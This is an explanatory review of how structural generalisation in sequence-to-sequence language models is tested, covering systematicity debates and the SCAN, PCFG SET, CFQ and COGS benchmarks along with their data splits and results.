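# How structural generalisation in sequence-to-sequence language models is tested

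## What structural generalisation is and how a test of it is built

A sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model is a neural network that maps an input string to an output string. Examples include translation systems and programs that turn questions into database queries. Structural generalisation means correctly handling sentence structures that did not occur in a model's training data, though their parts did. People do this without noticing. A reader who has seen "the cake on the plate" only as the object of a sentence, as in "Emma ate the cake on the plate", can still understand it as the subject, as in "The cake on the plate burned". Experiments are needed to find out whether seq2seq models can do this too and what helps them, and the results depend heavily on how researchers divide the data into training and test sets.

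### Encoders, decoders and logical forms

Most seq2seq models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the input as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into lists of numbers that reflect each token and its context. The decoder produces the output one token at a time. At each step it uses the encoder's numbers and the output so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern these computations, so that the correct next token becomes more probable. Some researchers start from random weights and train on the task alone. Others fine-tune a model such as BART or T5, which has already been trained on large amounts of general text, by continuing its training on examples of the task.

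The task in most of the experiments is semantic parsing, in which the input is a sentence and the output is its logical form, a formula that states what the sentence means. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, a benchmark of computer-generated English sentences, pair "A cat smiled" with this formula:

`cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1)`

Here x1 stands for a cat, x2 stands for a smiling event, and the second half of the formula marks the cat as the agent of that event. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. Semantic parsing suits these tests because the formula shows which words the model has connected.

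The usual score is exact match, which counts an output as right only if all of it agrees with the reference. This is harsh, because a long formula with one wrong index scores the same as nonsense. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, relax it slightly by ignoring the order of the terms, since "A AND B" means the same as "B AND A".

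### Lexical, structural and length generalisation

Suppose a model trains on five sentences, each with its logical form:

- A hedgehog ate the cake.
- The baby liked the cake.
- Noah ate the cake on the plate.
- The cake burned.
- The cake burned and Noah smiled.

The word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, and a noun phrase with a prepositional phrase inside it ("the cake on the plate") appears only as an object. The longest sentence has seven words. Three new sentences then each pose a different problem.

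| Test sentence | Words | What is new | Kind of generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baby liked the hedgehog. | 5 | "hedgehog" as an object | lexical |
| The cake on the plate burned. | 6 | a noun phrase with a prepositional phrase as a subject | structural |
| A hedgehog ate the cake and Noah ate the cake on the plate. | 13 | the length | length |

A model shows lexical generalisation when it correctly handles a known word in a known structure that never contained that word in training. For example, if the training data includes "The baby liked the cake", the model only has to put another noun in place of "cake". *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates.

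For "The cake on the plate burned" the training data offer no template. The model has to produce something like this:

`*cake(x1); *plate(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`

The asterisks mark "the", `nmod` links a noun to its modifier, and `theme` marks the thing that undergoes the event. The training data contains every word and the whole phrase "the cake on the plate", but never has that phrase in front of a verb. The noun next to "burned" is now "plate", so a model that attached each verb to the nearest noun on its left would wrongly label the plate, instead of the cake, as the theme.

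Length generalisation means correctly handling inputs or outputs longer than any in training. The third test sentence is an example, because it joins two training sentences with "and", as was done before with two shorter ones. In practice length and structure often change together. For example, adding "on the floor" to "Ava saw a ball in a bowl on the table" makes the sentence longer and also nests its prepositional phrases one level deeper. In the burning cake example, the structure changes but the length does not. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, point out that the training and test sentences of this type have the same length, so length cannot explain a failure on them.

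*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers, reserves the term "structural generalisation" for whether a model handles grammatical form correctly, regardless of whether it gets the meaning right. Studies of semantic parsing, however, use the term in the sense given above, which requires the correct meaning as well.

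### Systematicity and productivity

The question predates sequence-to-sequence models. In the 1980s many cognitive scientists took up connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple connected units. The best-known attack on it, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued from two properties of human language. Productivity is the capacity, in principle, to understand an unlimited number of sentences with finite means. Systematicity means that anyone who can understand certain sentences can also understand certain others. Fodor and Pylyshyn put more weight on systematicity because it doesn't require claiming that human linguistic capacity is unlimited.

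Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is that no native speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl without knowing how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know only one of the two, since one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. If sentences have constituents, we can explain why native speakers know both. "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, "loves" is a transitive verb, and the pattern noun phrase, verb, noun phrase yields both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts also have constituents, and that connectionist networks therefore fail as theories of the mind at the level of thought.

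Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of systematicity, which correct behaviour alone does not provide. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A simple list reproduces the language without error but does not explain why every speaker should have all four sentences and never just three. A perfect test score would not explain this either. Symbolic theories may not escape this problem either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that representations can have reusable parts without being systematic, so classical theories also need to explain systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that one can contrive an unsystematic symbolic system, for instance with a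 rule that allows only a in first place. They reply that such a rule is an extra complication that needs its own motivation, whereas systematicity comes by default.

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, made systematicity measurable by grading it according to how new the test sentences are. A network is weakly systematic if it can process new sentences after training in which every word has already appeared in every position it can occupy. A quasi-systematic network can also process embedded sentences such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if "Tom" has already appeared as an object in a simple training sentence such as "Jane saw Tom". A strongly systematic network can process words in positions where they never appeared in training. Hadley thought people clearly reach this level. For example, a child at the zoo who hears "this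 is an otter" may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues applied these levels to current benchmarks in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (June 2025). They suspect that a random split of SCAN, a set of artificial navigation commands, tests only weak systematicity, and they place every test case in COGS at the strong level. Hadley's scale therefore does not distinguish lexical generalisation (the hedgehog as object) from structural generalisation (the cake on the plate as subject).

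More broadly, Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which concerns whether a model's outputs are correct, from representational systematicity, which concerns how its internal states are organised. Most benchmarks measure behavioural systematicity, although Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with the representational kind. A model may produce correct outputs through a shortcut that the benchmark's designers overlooked, or it may have suitable representations but fail to use them. Vegner and colleagues therefore want behavioural results to be supported by studies of models' internal states.

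### Inductive bias

Training examples alone never determine how a learner handles new inputs. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, illustrate this with a quiz question: if f(3) is 6, what is f(4)? The answer is 7 if f adds three, 8 if f doubles its input, and 6 if f is constant. All three rules fit the one training example. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data.

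Formally, a test consists of training pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), held-out inputs xₙ₊₁ to xₖ, and two candidate rules C₁ and C₂. The rules agree on the training data, so that C₁(xᵢ) = C₂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i up to n, but differ on at least one held-out input. The experimenter trains the model on the pairs, gives it the held-out inputs and checks which rule's outputs it reproduces. Because the training data favour neither rule, a consistent preference has to come from the model's architecture, its training procedure or the effects of earlier training.

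"The cake on the plate" is an example of this. One rule says that any noun phrase may take a prepositional phrase. A narrower rule says that a noun phrase may take one when it is an object. The five training sentences fit both rules, and only a sentence such as "The cake on the plate burned" distinguishes them. Kim and Linzen argue that children end up with the general rule even though they probably do not hear modifiers in every position. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite work by the psychologist Steven Pinker for the similar claim that children never go through a stage in which noun phrases have one internal structure as subjects and another as objects. A model that learns the narrow rule still fits its training data, so a test of structural generalisation checks whether the model's bias matches the human one.

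### What a held-out test needs

The training data must contain the parts of each test sentence but not their combination. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) turns this into two principles. Each basic element, or atom, should be about as frequent in the test data as in the training data, and the ways of combining atoms, or compounds, should differ as much as possible between the two. For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" If the verb "direct" had been missing from training, a wrong answer would show only that the model did not know the word.

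Kim and Linzen follow the same logic when they leave a single sentence with "hedgehog" in the training data. The model needs that sentence to learn what the word means, but if the training data showed hedgehogs in every role, there would be nothing to generalise. For each gap, they generate test items from a separate grammar that produces only the missing pattern, and together these items form the generalisation set. They also keep an ordinary test set that resembles the training data. This control is necessary because a model that fails on familiar kinds of sentence has not learned the task, so its failures on unfamiliar ones are weak evidence about structural generalisation.

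For decades, researchers split their data into training and test sets at random, as Hupkes and colleagues recount. Random splits don't work for this purpose, as Hadley's criticism of a 1990 experiment shows. The psychologists Mark St. John and James McClelland generated all 2,000 active and passive sentences that ten nouns and ten verbs allowed, trained a network on 1,750 of them and tested it on the other 250. Each noun appears in a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. For training to lack that noun in that position, all 200 would have to be among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely in a random split. The training set therefore almost certainly contained every word in every position.

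A random split also tends to put the same structures in training and test. If one sentence in a hundred had a prepositional phrase in its subject, a random training sample of 24,000 sentences would contain about 240 of them, and a model could score well on the test by recognising structures it had seen in training. Keysers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how far the compounds in training and test diverge. A random split of CFQ, their collection of questions about films and the people who make them, scores 0.000.

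Structural generalisation is harder to test in pre-trained models. An experimenter can keep a structure out of the fine-tuning data, but ordinary English text is full of subjects like "the cake on the plate", so only the step from that structure to its logical form is new to the model. People outside the company that built a model may also not know what text it was trained on. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

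Researchers also dispute whether the test is fair. According to Moisio and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a training set is fair if a simple learner could use it to solve the test by memorising which kinds of argument each operation takes. Testing "the hedgehog" is fair by this standard, because all simple noun phrases have logical forms of the same shape. Testing "the cake on the plate" as a subject is not, because its logical form has a different shape, which the operation that builds sentences from subjects never takes in training. In 2025 Jabbar and colleagues went further and called the task ill-posed.

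Moisio and colleagues reply that meeting the condition is enough to make a test fair, but that a test can also be fair without meeting it. They appeal to human readers, who understand a sentence whose subject is thirty or forty words long and arranged in a way they have never seen. That is a good reason to keep the test, but the comparison is uneven because people have read varied sentences for years, while a model trained from scratch is trained only on a small artificial fragment of English. A low score may reflect the limits of that fragment as much as those of the architecture.

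Some tests of structural generalisation hold out combinations of known parts, as in SCAN and CFQ, or whole sentence structures, as in COGS and its successor SLOG. Others nest phrases more deeply than the training data does. Some studies keep the model fixed and change the benchmark, altering either the notation of the logical forms or the variety of the training sentences. Others train a model on data that two rules fit equally well and observe which rule it adopts. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) treats semantic parsing as one of several transformations of syntactic structure, which links it to experiments where a model must learn such a transformation from about a hundred examples. Researchers use parsers with trees or word types built in for comparison. More recent studies give the same tests to models that have been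 trained on many small tasks or that work from examples in a prompt. Researchers also use probes and interventions to look for the structure inside the network.

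## Tests that hold out combinations of known parts: SCAN and CFQ

A small artificial language lets an experimenter control exactly what a model sees in training, by generating every sentence the grammar allows and holding out only certain combinations. Lake and Baroni (2017) did this in *Generalization without Systematicity* with SCAN, which pairs each navigation command with the actions that carry it out.

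### The SCAN commands

SCAN has four verbs, "walk", "look", "run" and "jump". Each can take "left" or "right", so that "jump left" means turn left and then jump. "Turn left" and "turn right" mean the turn alone. This makes ten phrases with a direction. Each has a version with "opposite", which doubles the turn before the action, and one with "around", which repeats the turn and the action four times to make a full circle. Together with the four bare verbs, that makes 34 phrases. Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102. Any two of the 102 can be joined by "and", or by "after", which means the second is carried out first. This adds 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,808 commands, for a total of 20,910.

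Translating a command into actions works from the outside in. Take "jump around left twice":

1. "X twice" means the actions for X, two times. Here X is "jump around left".
2. "U around left", where U is a verb, means a left turn followed by the action for U, four times over.
3. "Jump" means JUMP.

Steps 2 and 3 give `LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP`, and step 1 repeats this sequence, for a total of sixteen actions. The rules for "twice" and "around" are the same for every verb. Once a learner has these rules, it only needs to learn what "jump" means to carry out every command that contains it.

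### How recurrent networks did on the original splits

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read the input one word at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. They tried 180 configurations on each division of the data and trained each one five times. The table gives the average accuracy of the best configuration for each test, and of the configuration that did best overall.

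| Split | What the test set contains | Best for this test | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 20% of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | commands that need 24 to 48 actions (training stops at 22) | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" | longer commands with "turn left", which training shows only on its own | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "Jump" | longer commands with "jump", which training shows only on its own | 1.2% | 0.08% |

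The random split is easier than its small training sets suggest. The best overall network got about 93% of new commands right after training on 4% of the commands, and about 54% after training on 2%. But even 2% of SCAN is about 418 commands, nearly all of which join two of the 102 shorter phrases, so each phrase appears about eight times. A network could do well by memorising the 102 phrases and learning a rule for joining two of them.

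On the length split, the networks succeeded almost only on outputs just beyond the training range, and accuracy fell sharply between 25 and 26 actions. The decoder may have learned to stop too early, so Lake and Baroni ignored every attempt to stop until the output had the correct length. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for the best network on this split, but only from 13.8% to 23.6% for the best overall network. The better of the two still got only 22.8% of the 48-action commands right, compared with 95.76% of those with 24 actions. Stopping early therefore explains some of the errors, and how many depends on the network.

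The gap between "turn left" and "jump" is the most instructive result, because the two commands have the same status in the input but their actions are used differently in the output. The action LTURN also appears in the answers to "walk left", "run around left" and many other commands, so the network often practises producing it as part of a longer sequence. In training, JUMP appears only as the whole answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni suggested that this difference explains the gap, and a later control experiment supports them. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout the data. The word was as rare as before, but its action was now common, and a Transformer became nearly perfect on the split.

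The network also handled "turn left" less systematically than its 90% score suggests. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, all 45 errors were on commands that joined another command to plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", which a person who understood the first command would presumably also understand.

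Lake and Baroni also tested whether adding a few longer commands with "jump" to the training data would be enough. With 8 different commands added, the best network for this test got 38.3% of the remaining ones right. With 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network generalised usefully from a few dozen examples, but the gradual rise in accuracy looks more like accumulating cases than finding a rule.

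### Familiar words in new combinations

The "jump" split partly measures how quickly a network can form a good internal representation of a word it has seen in only one command. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) tried to remove this difficulty in *Rearranging the Familiar* by holding out combinations of words that are each frequent in training. They tested a recurrent network that had done well on the random split.

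When the training data lacked only "jump around right" and showed "around right" with the other three verbs, the network's test accuracy was 98.43%. When the data lacked "around right" with every verb, accuracy was 2.46%, although the data contained many examples of "around left" and "right". Length does not explain such failures, because the network also did poorly on a phrase shorter than those it was trained on. In that condition, the training data included "run opposite right" and "jump around right" but never a verb directly followed by "right", and accuracy on commands containing this shorter phrase was only 23.49%.

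Adding a single verb to the training set produced most of the improvement. Once the set included "look around right" and the commands built from it, the network could carry out "jump around right" almost perfectly. It needed 64 such commands to reach about 70% accuracy, and accuracy peaked at 512. Loula and colleagues interpret this result as Lake and Baroni interpreted their own curve, as a sign that the network accumulates evidence for particular cases.

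The "around right" test in SCAN is strictly a test of lexical generalisation, though people often cite it as the more structural of the SCAN tests. The training data contains the pattern "verb, around, direction" with "left", and "right" only has to take the same place. The test may be hard because SCAN has just two direction words, so a learner has to conclude from "left" alone that "around" works with directions in general. The "jump" test may have a similar problem, since a learner has only three other verbs from which to learn how verbs combine.

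### Too few verbs, or the wrong architecture?

One response to these failures was to build the missing bias into the network. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (Russin, Jo and colleagues, 2019) splits the encoder into two streams. The first gives each word a fixed vector, regardless of its neighbours, so "jump" has the same vector wherever it appears. The model produces its output actions from these vectors alone. The second stream reads the words in order, but is used only to determine which word the decoder attends to at each step.

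On the "jump" split, this model reached a median accuracy of 91.0% over 25 runs. The mean was only 78.4%, because some random starting weights led to much worse results. When Russin and colleagues let information about word order into the first stream, accuracy dropped, which supports their explanation of why the design works. On the length split, the model scored 15.2%, slightly below the ordinary recurrent networks in their comparison. A bias towards stable word meanings helps a model substitute one word for another but does not help it write longer outputs.

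Patel and colleagues changed the training data without changing the architecture. They added commands containing new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same rules as "walk", and removed other commands to keep the training set from growing. "Jump" still appeared in only one example, and the test set stayed the same. As the number of verbs rose, both Transformers and LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network) approached a perfect score. With enough verbs, a Transformer did well on 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number.

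They then made the test harder. In one version, the training data had 100 ordinary verbs and ten others, including "jump", that appeared only on their own. The best Transformer got 94.5% of the 77,060 test commands right. In another, they replaced the bare example of "jump" with a single longer command, such as "jump twice". The models then scored near zero with SCAN's original verbs but were again nearly perfect with 100 verbs.

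The extra verbs have to appear in multiple commands, though. Models struggled with one training set in which a few verbs had hundreds of commands each but most had only one. When there were few verbs, larger Transformers generalised worse than smaller ones, even though all did nearly perfectly on SCAN's random split.

Patel and colleagues looked for a cause in the vectors that represent the words. As the number of verbs grew, the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, so the network was more likely to treat them alike. Lake and Baroni had found that in networks that failed to generalise, the vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", but the vector for "jump" was not close to that of any other word.

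Another of their experiments separates learning a rule from keeping it. They trained a Transformer first on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. The model did very badly on "jump" when the second stage updated all the weights, but was nearly perfect when it updated only the word vectors and the output layer. So the network had learned the general rule in the first stage, and lost it when further training on a few verbs changed all the weights.

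These results are evidence against treating 1.2% accuracy as a limit of the architecture, but they do not show that ordinary networks generalise as people do. A person would not need dozens of verbs, and Patel and colleagues say that the bias they found is weaker than that of architectures designed for the task. Their experiments also test only new words in known positions, not the length or "around right" splits. Moisio and colleagues have since used over a hundred variants of SCAN to extend the argument from words to structures. Variety also affects results outside SCAN, at least in lexical tests. When Patel and colleagues removed example words from the COGS training data while holding its size at 2,500 sentences, accuracy on its lexical items fell. The original COGS has 80 such verbs and SCAN has three, which probably explains some of the difference between their scores.

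### Templates with slots

A third option is to change how the data are presented to the model. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, start from construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories in which speakers store partly filled patterns such as "the Xer the Yer". Their program takes sequences of up to four words from the training commands and blanks out some of the words to make templates such as "_ around _ twice". It then divides every command into the templates and words that score best. A penalty discourages templates that group commands with outputs of very different lengths. For instance, "look _ left" would cover both "look around left", which needs eight actions, and "look opposite left", which needs three.

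The program then replaces the words in the blanks with numbered slots. It does the same in the outputs, using one-word examples, such as "jump" and its action, as a dictionary. After training, it puts the original words back.

A standard Transformer trained this way scored 47.8% on "jump" and about 20% on "around right". Both scores were clearly higher than those of the same Transformer without templates, and "jump" never appeared in a longer command in the training data. With about 39% of the data, the model still scored 40.7% on "jump", but a similar reduction lowered its "around right" score to 9.4%.

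The method is best understood as an inductive bias outside the network. Replacing the verb with a slot turns "jump opposite left" and "walk opposite left" into the same string, so the preprocessing does part of the generalising. The preprocessing also makes mistakes that the network cannot undo. "Turn around right" and "walk around right" fit the same template, but the first requires four turns and the second requires four turns with four steps. Katrapati and Shrivastava name this as a source of errors. Adding more verbs is enough to bring an unmodified Transformer close to 100% on "jump", so the method's result is weak evidence that models need explicit constructions.

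In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), a model trained on randomly generated grammars scored 99.59% on SCAN, but Transformers trained on SCAN itself failed on its tests of length and new templates.

### What SCAN leaves out

High scores on SCAN would be weak evidence that a model can handle sentence structure. SCAN's grammar has no recursion, meaning that no phrase can contain another phrase of the same type, so it cannot test whether a model handles deeper nesting than it saw in training. The longest command has nine words, and "and" can join two phrases but never three. The outputs are also plain lists of actions, so a model never has to record which noun goes with which verb.

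SCAN scores also depend on details of the network that have little to do with composition. In a comparison by Russin and colleagues, one recurrent network's score on "turn left" rose from 59.1% to 90.8% when its decoder no longer received its own previous action as input, but its score on "jump" fell from 12.5% to 0.7%. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to Lake and Baroni, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

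### PCFG SET: a recursive language with five tests

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) designed PCFG SET, an artificial task that does have recursion. The inputs are instructions for editing strings of letters, and the outputs are the edited strings. For example, `append swap F G H , repeat I J` becomes `H G F I J I J`. The function `swap` exchanges the first and last letters of F G H, `repeat` doubles I J, and `append` puts the second result after the first. Since a function can apply to the result of another, instructions can nest to any depth. A probabilistic context-free grammar (the "PCFG" in the name) generates the instructions, and Hupkes and colleagues set its probabilities so that the instructions' lengths and depths resemble those of English sentences.

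They then asked five questions about three kinds of network: an LSTM, a Transformer, and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in small windows. Some of the scores measure accuracy, and others measure consistency, the share of cases in which a model gives the same answer to two versions of an input, whether or not the answer is right.

| Test | What the experimenters do | Score | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
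|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | test on new examples like those in training | accuracy | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | hold out four pairs of adjacent functions | accuracy | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | train on up to 8 functions, test on 9 or more | accuracy | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity | swap a function's name for a synonym that is equally common | consistency | 80% | 95% | 98% |
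| Substitutivity, harder version | swap in a synonym that occurs only in very short inputs | consistency | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | compare the answer to the whole input with the answer reached one step at a time | consistency | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | add exceptions to the training data and see whether the model applies the general rule to them | accuracy under the rule | 68% | 79% | 88% |

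The drop on the systematicity test surprised Hupkes and colleagues, since a model would seem to need to recombine functions to get 92% on the ordinary test. They suggest that the networks may learn frequent pairs of functions as single units, which works only for pairs that occur in training. The localism result fits that suggestion. In this test, the model solves the innermost instruction, the experimenters put its answer back into the input, and the process repeats until nothing is left to solve. A model that worked through the nested parts in order should give the same answer this way as when it solves the whole input at once, but the Transformer did so only about half the time.

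Results on PCFG SET show that "compositional" covers more than one ability. The convolutional network is almost as good as the Transformer with common synonyms but far behind with rare ones. The scores are less useful for ranking architectures, because Hupkes and colleagues used standard settings without tuning them, and they warn against general claims about the three types of architecture. The systematicity test is also less strict than its name implies. Vegner and colleagues point out that most functions have probably appeared in most positions during training, which puts the test on the lowest of Hadley's three levels.

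### CFQ and the measurement of novelty

In SCAN and PCFG SET, researchers chose by hand which combinations to hold out. Keysers and colleagues wanted a procedure to choose them across the whole dataset. They also wanted more realistic language, so they built CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), which contains 239,357 English questions.

The model's task is to turn a question into a query in SPARQL, a language for searching databases. For example, "Was M0 a screenwriter" becomes:

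`select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`

M0 is a placeholder for a name, so that the model does not have to learn thousands of names. The query counts how often M0 appears as a film writer in the Freebase database.

A program generated the questions and queries from 443 rules, against 38 for SCAN, and recorded which rules it applied to each example and how they fed into one another. The atoms are the individual rules. The compounds are pieces of this record in which several rules work together, for instance those that produce "Who directed" followed by a name. To measure how much training and test data differ, Keysers and colleagues use one formula for both:

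divergence = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)

Here p is the share of an atom or compound in the training data, q is its share in the test data, and the sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. The result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The exponent α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

An example with two compounds shows the effect of α. Suppose the training data contain only the first compound, while the test data contain both equally often. With α = 0.1, the sum is 1^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 + 0^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.54, so the divergence is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. The table compares this with two other cases.

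| Shares in training | Shares in test | Divergence at α = 0.1 | Divergence at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

In the second row the proportions are reversed, but the model has seen both compounds. The formula for atoms gives a large difference here, and the formula for compounds gives a small one. Because 0.1^0.1 is still 0.79, a compound that is rare in training counts almost as much as a common one, while a missing compound counts for nothing. The last row shows that the compound measure is also one-sided, since it changes little when training contains a compound that the test lacks. Both values of α suit the aim of testing familiar atoms in new compounds.

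A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split is one that makes the compound divergence as large as possible while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02. No one can check every possible split of so many examples. Keysers and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm, which adds examples one by one to the training or test set, each time choosing the one that brings the two divergences closest to their targets. It can also take examples out again if it gets stuck. The three MCD splits of CFQ have compound divergences of about 0.7. Three standard architectures, including a variant called the Universal Transformer, gave these average accuracies:

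| Model | CFQ, random split | CFQ, MCD splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Lack of data is an unlikely cause, since the CFQ training sets had about 96,000 examples and all three models stayed above 95% accuracy on a random split with a tenth as many. Many of the errors were omissions. Given "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best model omitted the condition "female" from its query.

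Keysers and colleagues also made splits with intermediate compound divergence and found that accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Across the splits, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11 to 22%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up study, the same relationship held for architectures designed for compositional generalisation. Moisio and colleagues, however, argue that growing evidence that diverse training data helps contradicts the idea that compound divergence explains why some splits are harder.

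*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) applies the method to datasets that were not generated by a grammar. These datasets have no record of rules to count, so the paper takes atoms and compounds from the target formulas instead. In a geography dataset, `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound. The paper also loosens the condition on atoms, requiring only that each one appear in training at least once.

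An MCD split changes many things at once, which is its main weakness as a diagnostic tool. In CFQ, the training data contain only 2 to 8% of the query patterns in the test set, compared with 73% for a random split, and the training queries are on average 16 to 27% shorter than the test queries. A model that scores 18% might be failing on length, new query patterns, particular pairs of rules or some mixture of these, and the score does not show which. Keysers and colleagues see the breadth as a virtue because the test covers many aspects of generalisation.

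Splits with similar compound divergences can also differ in difficulty. The three CFQ splits all have divergences between 0.69 and 0.71, but the models scored 29 to 37% on the first and averaged 15 to 19% across all three, which implies an average of only about 8 to 10% on the other two. Something that compound divergence does not measure made the first split much easier. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Sun and colleagues in which different benchmarks of compositional generalisation ranked the same modelling approaches differently. One would expect this if the benchmarks combine several kinds of novelty in different proportions.

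## Tests that hold out sentence structures: COGS and SLOG

Failures on COGS are easier to trace than failures on CFQ, because each part of the generalisation set tests a single pattern missing from the training set. Kim and Linzen chose these patterns on linguistic grounds. Most later work on structural generalisation uses COGS or its extension, SLOG.

### The formulas and the 21 types

The COGS grammar has 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs. Its sentence types cover an estimated 70 to 80% of naturally occurring English sentences, based on five corpora. The grammar restricts word choice only loosely, so it can generate implausible sentences, such as one in which a hippo paints.

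The formula for "The cake on the table burned", one of the test sentences, is:

`*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`

The `nmod` term links the cake to the table, and the `theme` term marks the cake as the thing that burned. Nouns with "the" go to the front, each followed by a semicolon. A noun with "a" goes among the later terms, and a name such as "Noah" has no variable. The terms after the semicolons follow the order of the words they come from. Compare the formula for a training sentence, "Noah ate the cake on the plate":

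`*cake(x3); *plate(x6); eat.agent(x1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x1, x3) AND cake.nmod.on(x3, x6)`

Here the `nmod` term comes last, while in the test formula it comes before the verb's term and has lower numbers. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that such incidental details distort the results.

Kim and Linzen sampled 30,000 sentences and used 24,000 of them for training, 3,000 for development and 3,000 for an ordinary test set. They then added 140 single words with their meanings to the training data, along with 15 examples that introduce the words under test, such as the one sentence with "hedgehog". This makes 24,155 training examples. The generalisation set has 1,000 items for each of 21 types, or 21,000 in total. The first three groups in the table contain the 18 lexical types, and the last two the three structural ones.

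| Group | Types | Training example | Test example | Transformer accuracy by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known word in a new role | 9 | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. | 0–87% |
| Verb in a new construction | 6 | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. | 38–99% |
| Noun with a new class of verb | 3 | The cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. | 45–69% |
| Modified noun phrase in a new role | 1 | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. | 0% |
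| Deeper nesting | 2 | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Liam hoped that Ava said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | 0% |

### The original scores

Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer, a left-to-right LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM from scratch. All three scored 96 to 99% on the ordinary test set. On the generalisation set, the Transformer averaged 35%, the left-to-right LSTM 32% and the bidirectional LSTM 16%. Scores on this set varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 percentage points.

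Lexical generalisation was also far from solved at this stage. The Transformer averaged only about 41% on the 18 lexical types. When Kim and Linzen raised the number of examples per tested word from one to 100, its overall score rose to 63%, but its structural scores stayed at zero. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that lexical and structural generalisation differ in kind, because the extra sentences contained more uses of the held-out words but no new structures.

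Some lexical scores also depend on the form of the output. The Transformer was almost perfect at turning active verbs into passives, perhaps because the formula for "The book was seen" is also the start of the formula for "The book was seen by Emma". It moved a common noun from object to subject 87% of the time but a name only 45% of the time, although names have simpler formulas.

Kim and Linzen acknowledge that the test with modified subjects may be harder than anything children face. In a corpus of speech to children, they found 13 declarative sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject, compared with over 100 with one in the object. They also found many free-standing phrases such as "a disk from a game". The COGS training data has neither modified subjects nor free-standing phrases, and Kim and Linzen leave open whether people could learn the general rule from such data.

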